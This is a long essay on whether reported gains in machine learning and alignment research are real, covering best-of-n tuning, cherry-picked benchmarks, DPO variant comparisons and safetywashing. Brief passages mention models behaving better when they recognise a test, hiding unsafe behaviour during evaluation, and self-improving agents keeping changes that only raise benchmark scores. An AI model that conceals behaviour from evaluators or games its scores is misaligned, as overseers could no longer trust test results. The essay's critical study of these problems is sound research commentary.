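New methods often come with new settings. For example, in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) added to DPO a penalty with two settings, one for its strength and one for how much change it tolerates. They ran DPO and four other baselines themselves, and nothing in the paper suggests that they tuned the baselines unfairly. But trying five values of one setting and four of the other would already mean 20 combinations.

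Suppose that a new method and its baseline are equally good, that none of the 20 combinations makes any real difference, and that scores vary from run to run following a normal distribution. The author runs the baseline once and the new method 20 times, then reports the best result. The baseline's expected score is the average. The expected value of the highest of n results, in standard deviations above the average, is

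E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. For 20 tries this comes to about 1.87.

| Settings tried | Expected advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The author will also nearly always have a gain to report. All 21 runs are equally likely to score highest, so the baseline does so only one time in 21.

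On AIME'24, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hochlehnert and colleagues used as a baseline had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With that much variation, trying 20 settings and reporting the best would produce an expected gain of about nine points even if none of the settings improved the model. The best method they tested on that model, DeepScaleR, had a real advantage of 8.3 points, averaged over ten runs. An author can remove the false gain by rerunning the best setting with new seeds, because a setting that doesn't improve the model then has an expected advantage of zero.

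*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a test of this effect on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The scores were within each other's margins of error, but a company that published only the higher one would have gained four places.

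### Choosing and reusing the tests

Authors can also choose which benchmarks to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets. By reporting only four data sets, a common number in that field, an author could make any one of six methods rank first, and any one of ten rank in the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately worthless method that beat a standard baseline on all 20 data sets its inventors chose to show.

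A method's ranking also depends on the choice of data sets and performance measure. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), these choices affected the ranking of 13 methods more than how the analysts averaged results or filled in missing ones. Leaving out difficult data sets can make a method look much stronger to readers who compare averages across papers. In an example from *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), dropping the three hardest of eight data sets raised a method's average accuracy by up to 8.66 points.

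Even a well-chosen test gradually loses its value if researchers use it to make decisions. They should tune a method on one set of data and use the test set only at the end. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers had no separate tuning data and reported the highest test score from checks made at intervals during training.

A reported gain can disappear on a newer test. Hochlehnert and colleagues looked at two methods, Oat-Zero and LIMR, that use reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics. On AIME'24, the original model scored 20.7%, Oat-Zero 28.0% and LIMR 30.7%. On AIME'25, they scored 8.7%, 8.8% and 7.8%, respectively. The 2025 problems were harder, which might explain part of the lost advantage, but models trained on worked solutions kept most of theirs.

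*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examined the same problem in AI agents that modify themselves and keep any change that raises their benchmark score. Under existing procedures, up to 20.7% of the changes they kept were not real improvements. A procedure that corrected for repeated testing cut this to zero, and the agents' final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

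Splitting one study into several papers makes these problems harder to see. Suppose a team trains a model once, compares it with one baseline on three benchmarks, and writes a separate paper about each benchmark. A reader sees three gains, but a single lucky training run could have produced them all.

Splitting a study into several papers also hides how many things a team tried. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, and one scored 4.1 points higher. Its p-value was 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 1.3% of the time. In a paper of its own, the result would pass the usual 5% threshold. But across 19 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result 22% of the time, and this one failed the stricter threshold Li used to account for the number of tests. How often alignment researchers split their studies is unknown.

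### How many reported gains are real?

A simple formula combines these problems. Let π be the share of new methods that are truly better than their baselines, P the chance that a paper detects a real improvement, and a the chance that it reports a gain for a method that is no better. The share of reported gains that are real, called the positive predictive value, is

PPV = π × P / (π × P + (1 − π) × a)

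*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the argument famous in medicine, using slightly different notation. The table applies it to invented numbers. In the first three rows, 5% of methods are better than their baselines, and papers detect half of the better methods.

| Papers | Real gains reported | False gains reported | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 papers, a = 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 34% |
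| 1,000 papers, a = 0.05 | 25 | 47.5 | 34% |
| 100 papers, a = 0.3 | 2.5 | 28.5 | 8% |
| The first 100, plus 100 weaker papers | 3 | 34.45 | 8% |

With careful testing, about a third of the reported gains are real. If weak baselines and selective reporting raise the false-positive rate to 30%, the share drops to 8%. In the best-of-20 example, the false-positive rate is 95%, so a reported gain is almost no evidence of a real one.

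The number of papers cancels out of the fraction, so doubling the papers in the earlier example with 24 winners left the share of real improvements unchanged. Adding papers lowers the share only if the new papers have weaker ideas or less careful tests. In the last row, only one of the 100 extra methods is better than its baseline, and the false-positive rate for the extra papers is 30%. The literature then contains slightly more real gains, but they make up a much smaller part of it.

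Ioannidis describes an exception, in which many teams test the same idea and readers notice only the successes. If ten teams test a worthless idea, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will report a gain. With the table's other numbers, the share of ideas with a reported gain that really work falls from 34% with one team to 12% with ten. This could easily happen in preference training, where many groups can use the same models and data and nobody expects them to publish failures.

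Extra studies help if readers look at all the results. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the table's first row, requiring two independent successes would raise that share from 34% to 84%. With a false-positive rate of 30%, however, it would rise only from 8% to 13%. Two teams that copy the same weak baseline also don't count as independent.

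Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis, agreed that false claims are common but called his proof partly circular, because the model behind the formula allows even good studies to provide only modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. This is a limitation for alignment methods, which may be slightly better, or better only on some models. Nobody has measured π, P or a for alignment papers either, so neither 34% nor 8% is an estimate for the field.

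### What later comparisons found

The best-known early re-test was of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions, using nearly the same network design for each. For each version on each of four image collections, the study tried 100 combinations of settings, then retrained with the best combination 50 times using different random seeds. Given enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and the study found no evidence that any consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

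Their results are slightly better for one newer version, WGAN, than that conclusion suggests. Its average score beat the original's on all four collections, although the difference on handwritten digits was negligible. Another version was by far the best on faces but by far the worst of the seven on digits.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 13 metric learning methods published between 2006 and 2019 and found far smaller gains than the papers had implied. They tuned each method automatically on separate data and averaged ten final runs. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive method. In the re-test, the contrastive method had the highest top-match accuracy on bird photographs, at 68.1%, and the best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on shopping products.

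More recent re-tests have also found smaller gains. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for the other optimizers, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from OpenRS, a method with reported gains of 10 to 15%. The gains from DeepScaleR and from most methods that trained models on worked solutions held up in their tests.

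Re-tests also involve choices, and their results can disagree. Wen and colleagues rated the optimizer Muon above Mars, while a parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's team attributes most of this disagreement to differences in how much data each study processed per training step. Researchers are also more likely to re-test a field when they already doubt its results, so these cases probably make machine learning papers look worse than they generally are.

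### Who has a reason to check?

Ioannidis argues, without measuring either effect, that some academics run studies mainly to qualify for promotion or tenure, and that teams competing on a popular topic rush to publish their most impressive results. Similar pressures probably affect alignment researchers, since someone with a short fellowship or a conference deadline has more to gain from one more experiment on a new method than from a week improving the baseline. But there seems to be no direct evidence of how much hiring, fellowships or deadlines contribute to false gains in alignment.

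Selective reporting by companies is better documented. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena's rules let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

Cost explains only some of the missing checks. Lucic and colleagues needed nearly seven years of processor time for their comparison, and no journal or conference requires authors to do anything similar. But many useful checks are much cheaper. *Phantom Gains* (2026) lists seven measurement errors that arose in a single study of models trained on their own outputs. One was a test with too few questions, which would have suggested that this training lowered the rate at which models refuse harmful requests by 10 points. Working out the right size for that test cost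 $2, and the most expensive of the seven remedies, training with at least three seeds, cost $282.

Competition can also improve standards. Ioannidis acknowledges that popular fields sometimes attract larger and better studies, and researchers have now carefully re-tested results in crowded areas such as optimizers and mathematical reasoning.

### Do small steps add up?

Defenders of incremental papers can reply that even small gains are useful, because they accumulate when reported honestly. A 1.1-times speedup is valuable when training is expensive, and ten of them would make training about 2.6 times faster if they could all be combined.

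Hochlehnert and colleagues' results provide some support for this. They compared several methods of training the same 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. The original model scored 12.3% on AIME'24, while s1.1 scored 19.0%, OpenThinker 30.5% and OpenThinker2 53.0%. The order was the same on the 2025 contest. But OpenThinker2 did worse than OpenThinker on three other benchmarks, so not all of its progress was general.

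Small gains are much harder to confirm than large ones. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gain needs about 15 runs of each method. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 360 runs of each, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Yet most papers on judged benchmarks don't mention repeating the evaluation.

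## Do the many variants of Direct Preference Optimization improve on the original?

Preference training is a good place to look for fair comparisons because so many papers propose small changes to the same method, DPO, which now has dozens of variants. Most of them change only the loss, a formula that gives a lower number the closer a model comes to the behaviour its trainers want. When researchers tested many of these losses under the same conditions, hardly any reliably outperformed the original, and other choices, such as the training data, often mattered more.

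### How DPO works

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. They then collect preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l.

In the older method, the reward model gives every answer a score r(x, y). It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

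P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model. Without the penalty, the model could learn to write strange text that the reward model overrates.

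Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives DPO from this setup. The language model π that achieves the best balance of reward and penalty has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

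r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The two answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a formula for people's preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. DPO trains π to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under that formula. If

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

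then the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βh).

h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero. Each training step pushes h up, with each pair weighted in proportion to σ(−βh), so the pairs the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

### What IPO and SimPO change

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so a model can always lower it by pushing the two answers further apart, even when people only slightly preferred one of them. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives h a target instead:

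IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, which saves memory. It compares the average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), so that long answers don't have lower scores just for being long. It also asks the chosen answer to win by a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer.

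The table follows one preference pair with invented numbers. The chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20, and the reference model gives them log probabilities of −40 and −30. DPO and IPO use β = 0.1, and SimPO uses β = 2 and γ = 1. The three losses have different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| Point in training | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | h | DPO loss | IPO loss | SimPO loss |
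|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Later | −38 | −33 | 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Later still | −36 | −38 | 12 | 0.26 | 49 | 0.31 |
| Alternative: both answers less likely | −42 | −37 | 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.44 |

IPO's target here is 5, so its loss reaches zero in the second row and then rises sharply, while the other two losses keep falling. In the last row, the model is less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start, but the DPO loss is the same as in the second row because h is the same. Lambert describes this drop in probability as a known side effect of DPO. The lost probability must go to other answers, which no one has compared. Several variants are designed to prevent this drop.

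A variant can also be useful without scoring higher. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons between two answers. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. But most papers on variants also report better scores than DPO, and other researchers can test those claims.

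### Twenty losses in one codebase

The largest direct test of DPO's variants is Li's study of March 2026, which made about 240 training runs with the same code. Each run started from one of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Li tested the trained models on 1,319 other problems from it. The study used about 235 hours of processor time on high-end chips, worth roughly $705.

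Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. DPO averaged 49.8%, and eleven variants scored higher and eight lower. ORPO came first, with the 4.1-point lead mentioned earlier. Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the 19 comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.0026, and none of the 11 gains met it. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

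That threshold is hard to meet with so few runs. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but this can't be right if a lead of four points was too small. The results make very large gains unlikely but don't rule out gains of two or three points, which many developers would want.

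ORPO's lead may also come partly from its built-in SFT. Li found that SFT alone, on correct worked solutions, reached 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO.

SimPO's settings probably explain much of its poor result. Li used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the same β as for DPO. These values require the chosen answer's average log probability per token to be 5 higher than the rejected answer's, so its typical token must be about 150 times as likely. In the invented example, where β = 2 and γ = 1, a factor of 1.6 is enough. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, used a β of 2 or 10 in their own SimPO runs, depending on the data. Li writes that the variants ran at their published defaults and that tuning each one would probably not have changed the conclusion, but that seems doubtful for SimPO.

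### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also ran a smaller set of methods at all four model sizes. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with each method. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers from the model during training. The last column also counts correct answers that are not in the required format.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
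|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods (those that don't sample new answers during training) at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ranked first at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but last at 7 billion. If rankings generally change with model size like this, a researcher who can train only small models could discard the method that would work best on a large one.

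The reversal looks smaller under lenient scoring, which puts DPO first and SimPO fourth of five, less than a point ahead of SFT. Li acknowledges that formatting explains part of the change. SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its lenient one, which can happen if a model gives the right answer in the right place and then writes other numbers. Formatting also dominated the results at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model solved 62.9% of problems under lenient marking and 10.7% under strict.

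The seed fault mentioned earlier matters most here. Li's code didn't pass each run's seed to the data shuffler, so repeated SFT and preference training runs used the training data in the same order and nearly always got identical scores, at every model size. SGRPO's scores still varied between seeds. After finding the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each and did a few new runs at 3 billion, but didn't repeat the runs at 0.5 or 7 billion. The ranking of methods at 7 billion is therefore based on effectively one run per method.

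The repaired runs show that a single run can be misleading. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO's score dropped from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is only two points.

It is unclear whether the fault affected the comparison of 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of the 20 had exactly the same final training loss for all five seeds, as the fault would cause, but also that the accuracy of each one varied somewhat. The test always takes the model's most likely next token, so identical models should get identical scores. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy.

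IPO did look better than DPO in the repaired runs. Its three runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, while DPO's three scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. Li groups the two as methods with similar results, but a three-point gap with no overlap is fairly good evidence of a real difference on this task at this model size. At 7 billion parameters, DPO was ahead by 2.5 points, again with one run each.

Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently from the smaller ones, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got similar scores. This is some evidence that LoRA wasn't the cause, but the formatting failures at that size could have hidden a difference.

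The differences between methods also largely disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K scores ranged over 19.3 points, from SimPO's 38.7% to SGRPO's 58.0%, but the same models were within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The choice of questions alone gives each MATH score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the models' order on that test is uninformative. On three tests of general reasoning, every method's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The choice of loss function seems to have affected mainly how well a model learned one kind of problem and its answer format. None of Li's tests measured honesty, refusal of harmful requests or anything else specific to safety.

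### How much depends on DPO's own settings?

Li used one learning rate for every method and model size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that this could change which method comes out ahead. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and changed nothing else about DPO.

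At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win about 84% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model it started from by 176 points. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. A badly tuned baseline could therefore account for a large reported gain over DPO.

Good settings for one model were often bad for another. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations they had tried at every size. The rankings for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models agreed, as did those for the three larger models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Li's reversal occurred over a similar range of sizes, so it may be partly due to a fixed learning rate that suited different methods at different sizes. Testing this would require a study that tunes every method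 at every size.

The best settings also depended on the training data. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that worked best with one preference data set was the worst of those compared on another. Choosing settings by the loss on held-out pairs, a common shortcut, also worked poorly. On the smallest model, it selected the combination with the worst chat quality.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the 295 points must be due to luck. Even with one seed each, examining two settings of one method took 11,849 hours of processor time, about 50 times as much as Li's study. Tuning 20 losses this thoroughly at several sizes would cost far more than most academic groups can afford.

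### Do other comparisons agree?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned their methods much more carefully than Li did. They compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Their main tests measured how well Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters followed instructions, as judged by another language model. They also checked the results on Mistral and Qwen models and on mathematics. After tuning, every variant did about as well as DPO or worse.

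Gorbatovski and colleagues did find that it mattered whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between the two answers. Pointwise losses push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. The pairwise losses generally did better in their tests, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. One plausible reason is that some prompts make both answers look good or bad, and a pairwise loss cancels out anything the two answers share. Li's results don't show this pattern. Cal-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues class as pointwise, scored 2.4 points above DPO, while the pairwise SimPO came last. But Li didn't tune the losses, so Gorbatovski's team has the better evidence on this point.

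Their study also shows that changes made for a comparison can help a variant. The original ORPO has no β and includes SFT in its loss. The team added a β and moved SFT into a separate, earlier stage, and both changes improved ORPO's results. Five to ten percent of the SFT data was enough for most methods to reach 95% of their full score.

The broadest comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google, 2025), tested 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs. The researchers gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings, after consulting the original inventors about which values to use. Their models had 2 billion parameters and learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless answers. The leading group included DPO, IPO and three methods that aren't variants of DPO (Reinforce, GRPO and Best-of-N),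 but not KTO or the four other relatives of DPO they tested.

That result supports DPO as a strong baseline, but it is too imprecise to detect small differences between methods. Spangher and colleagues judged each model on 200 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and they estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, so it isn't quite the method most variants were meant to improve.

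Smaller comparisons in papers on other subjects give similar results. Before choosing a loss for its main experiments, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on writing product reviews in a particular user's style. None beat DPO consistently, and some did noticeably worse. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) found that DPO beat KTO and ORPO at mathematical reasoning with an 11-billion-parameter model. Li found that both methods beat DPO on the same test with a much smaller model, but neither gain was statistically significant.

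### The case for particular variants

People who propose variants can reasonably reply that averages over a few tasks can hide a method's advantages. Fan and colleagues start from a real difficulty with SimPO, whose parameter γ has different effects on different data. On pairs whose two answers were close in quality, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised SimPO's win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with a large difference in quality, the same change made almost no difference. Developers who don't know which kind of data they have would need many trial runs to choose γ.

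Fan and colleagues' variant, ξ-DPO, divides the difference between the two answers' scores by the size of their sum. This removes β and leaves one setting, ξ, which developers can choose from the data before training. Fan and colleagues report that ξ-DPO clearly outperforms existing methods and works well over a fairly wide range of ξ, but nobody else appears to have tested it yet. Because results depend so much on settings, a loss that reached DPO's best score with less tuning would be a real improvement even if it never exceeded that score.

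*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues for an addition called MaPPO, which uses prior knowledge to moderate how strongly a model learns from each pair. It reports gains from adding MaPPO to DPO and to four variants, including SimPO and IPO. MaPPO introduces no new settings, so these gains can't come from trying many values and keeping the best. Gains across five methods are also more convincing than a gain on one. But scores on one of the three benchmarks, MT-Bench, fell slightly for some of the methods. The paper attributes this to noisy scores and to models already being near the top of that benchmark, which would equally be reasons to discount small gains on it.

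IPO has the best record of the older variants. It did better than DPO in Li's repaired runs and was in the leading group in Spangher's study. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found no advantage over DPO after tuning, and DPO was ahead in Li's runs at 7 billion parameters. Trying both is a better way to choose between them than relying on any of the published rankings.

### What made a bigger difference

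The training data can matter more than the loss. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) kept DPO and its settings fixed and changed only the preference data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.1% on 14 benchmarks before DPO, 54.0% after DPO on the best of five public data sets, and 50.2% after DPO on the worst. A data set containing only programming examples raised one coding score from 57.9% to 70.7% but lowered a science test score from 55.0% to 45.1%.

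Many of the pairs may also be labelled the wrong way round. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with a separate reward model, its scores matched the recorded preference for only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the five data sets. Reward models make mistakes too, so not every mismatch is an error in the data. But the team then used these scores and other quality ratings to select pairs from all five sources, and the resulting collection did better on key benchmarks than the best single data set, despite being 30% smaller. However, they used the same training settings throughout, and Mahadik and colleagues showed that different data sets can need different settings, so some of the weaker data sets might have done better with their own.

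Lambert likewise considers the data and the starting model more important than the choice of algorithm. In Li's experiments, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% of the GSM8K problems before any further training, while the best method at 1.5 billion parameters reached 58.0%. Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points and the choice of loss for about one. The one-point estimate is hard to reconcile with IPO's three-point lead or SimPO's 11-point deficit, but model size surely matters more than the loss.

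It is less clear where the answers in a preference pair should come from. Lambert describes one approach that uses answers from the model being trained, so that it learns from its own mistakes. Another, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers, whoever wrote them. Lahlou and colleagues' experiment fits the second approach. They took correct solutions written by people and made the rejected versions by replacing the digits with random ones. DPO on these pairs raised their model's GSM8K score from 55.4% to 58.9%, though neither answer in a pair came from the model.

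Answers can also be fresh, written by the model during training, as in SGRPO. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems correctly to learn from its own successes. Generating fresh answers is slow. SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters, and Li didn't run it on the larger models. SGRPO also differs from DPO in its learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Details of the loss mattered a great deal among these methods, since two close relatives of SGRPO that also used fresh answers scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters.

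Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether developers who use fresh answers with DPO should choose carefully which pairs to label. Their method selected prompts where the model was uncertain, then pairs whose two answers differed widely by the model's own estimate. It won hardly any more comparisons than picking pairs at random, and each round of training took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained for harmlessness, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, while careful selection kept them almost unchanged.

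The choice of judge had a larger effect. With a weak judge, some models in the harmlessness experiments beat their starting versions in over 90% of comparisons scored by that same judge, but their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten points. A paper that reported only the win rate would have presented those models as a success.

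## Do published safety gains hold up outside their authors' own tests?

A well-tuned baseline and repeated runs can show that a new method really scores higher on a test, but not that the test measures safety. If it doesn't, every paper that relies on it has the same flaw. Researchers have re-examined tests and methods in several areas of alignment and found that some popular techniques did worse than much simpler ones. A few of the simpler techniques have worked for several teams.

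### Does a safety score measure safety?

More capable models tend to do better on most tests, and many safety tests are no exception. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how strong this tendency was. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put all the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that best spreads the models out. The weighted total is a model's capability score:

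capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ · bᵢⱼ

where bᵢⱼ is model i's standardised result on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the capability score is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

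| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
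| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mainly track capability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

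Their correlations are across different models, while most method papers compare one model before and after a change, so a larger model can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, may still be a fair way to compare techniques on a single model, even though it had a correlation of 0.955 with plain accuracy across chat models. But they argue that researchers often stop limiting a benchmark to such comparisons once it becomes popular. A method can also improve a single model's general capabilities, as DPO did with mathematics, so a paper still needs to report capability alongside safety.

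A high correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a safety benchmark invalid. A model that knows more may really be less likely to repeat a misconception. Ren and colleagues reply that, in that case, the problem will shrink as models improve, and safety researchers could spend their time on something else.

Strong negative correlations also deserve some suspicion. A model that knows almost no biology looks very safe on WMDP. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP a useful target because building a stronger model isn't enough to raise the safety score, but a method that damages all of a model's knowledge would raise it.

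They call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm", which their data don't support. MT-Bench mostly measures which answers people like, and a theorist who worries about models with the wrong goals wouldn't expect it to detect such models. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the correlations may have changed.

Test results can also mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. A comparison of two methods could then favour whichever one better teaches a model to behave well under observation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, notes that a model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation and suggests that a pass could be evidence of deception.

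### Is there any ground truth?

Some alignment researchers think that a flood of papers would do more damage in their field than in medicine, because they have nothing like a clinical trial. Cancer research also produces many papers of little value, but if a drug doesn't help patients, a trial will probably show this however popular the idea was. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for a highly capable model that conceals its aims, because the failure might be irreversible. Without such a check, a field tends to reward whatever its typical member finds convincing. If weak papers come to dominate, newcomers learn from them, funders consult the people who wrote them, and competent researchers have trouble finding one another's work.

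The usual reply is that many failures can already be measured. Today's models flatter users and give harmful answers to disguised requests, and researchers can count how often this happens before and after a change. Machine learning as a whole has grown enormously and kept improving, largely because people can test whether things work. Some researchers have chosen their projects on this basis. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work it can check on today's models.

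People who make the clinical-trial argument don't find this very reassuring. They think developers will notice and fix visible failures anyway, and that a field guided by good measurements will neglect the dangers that are hardest to measure. This is a serious worry about which topics researchers choose, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why readers can't tell good papers from bad ones, since most alignment papers concern problems that researchers can measure now.

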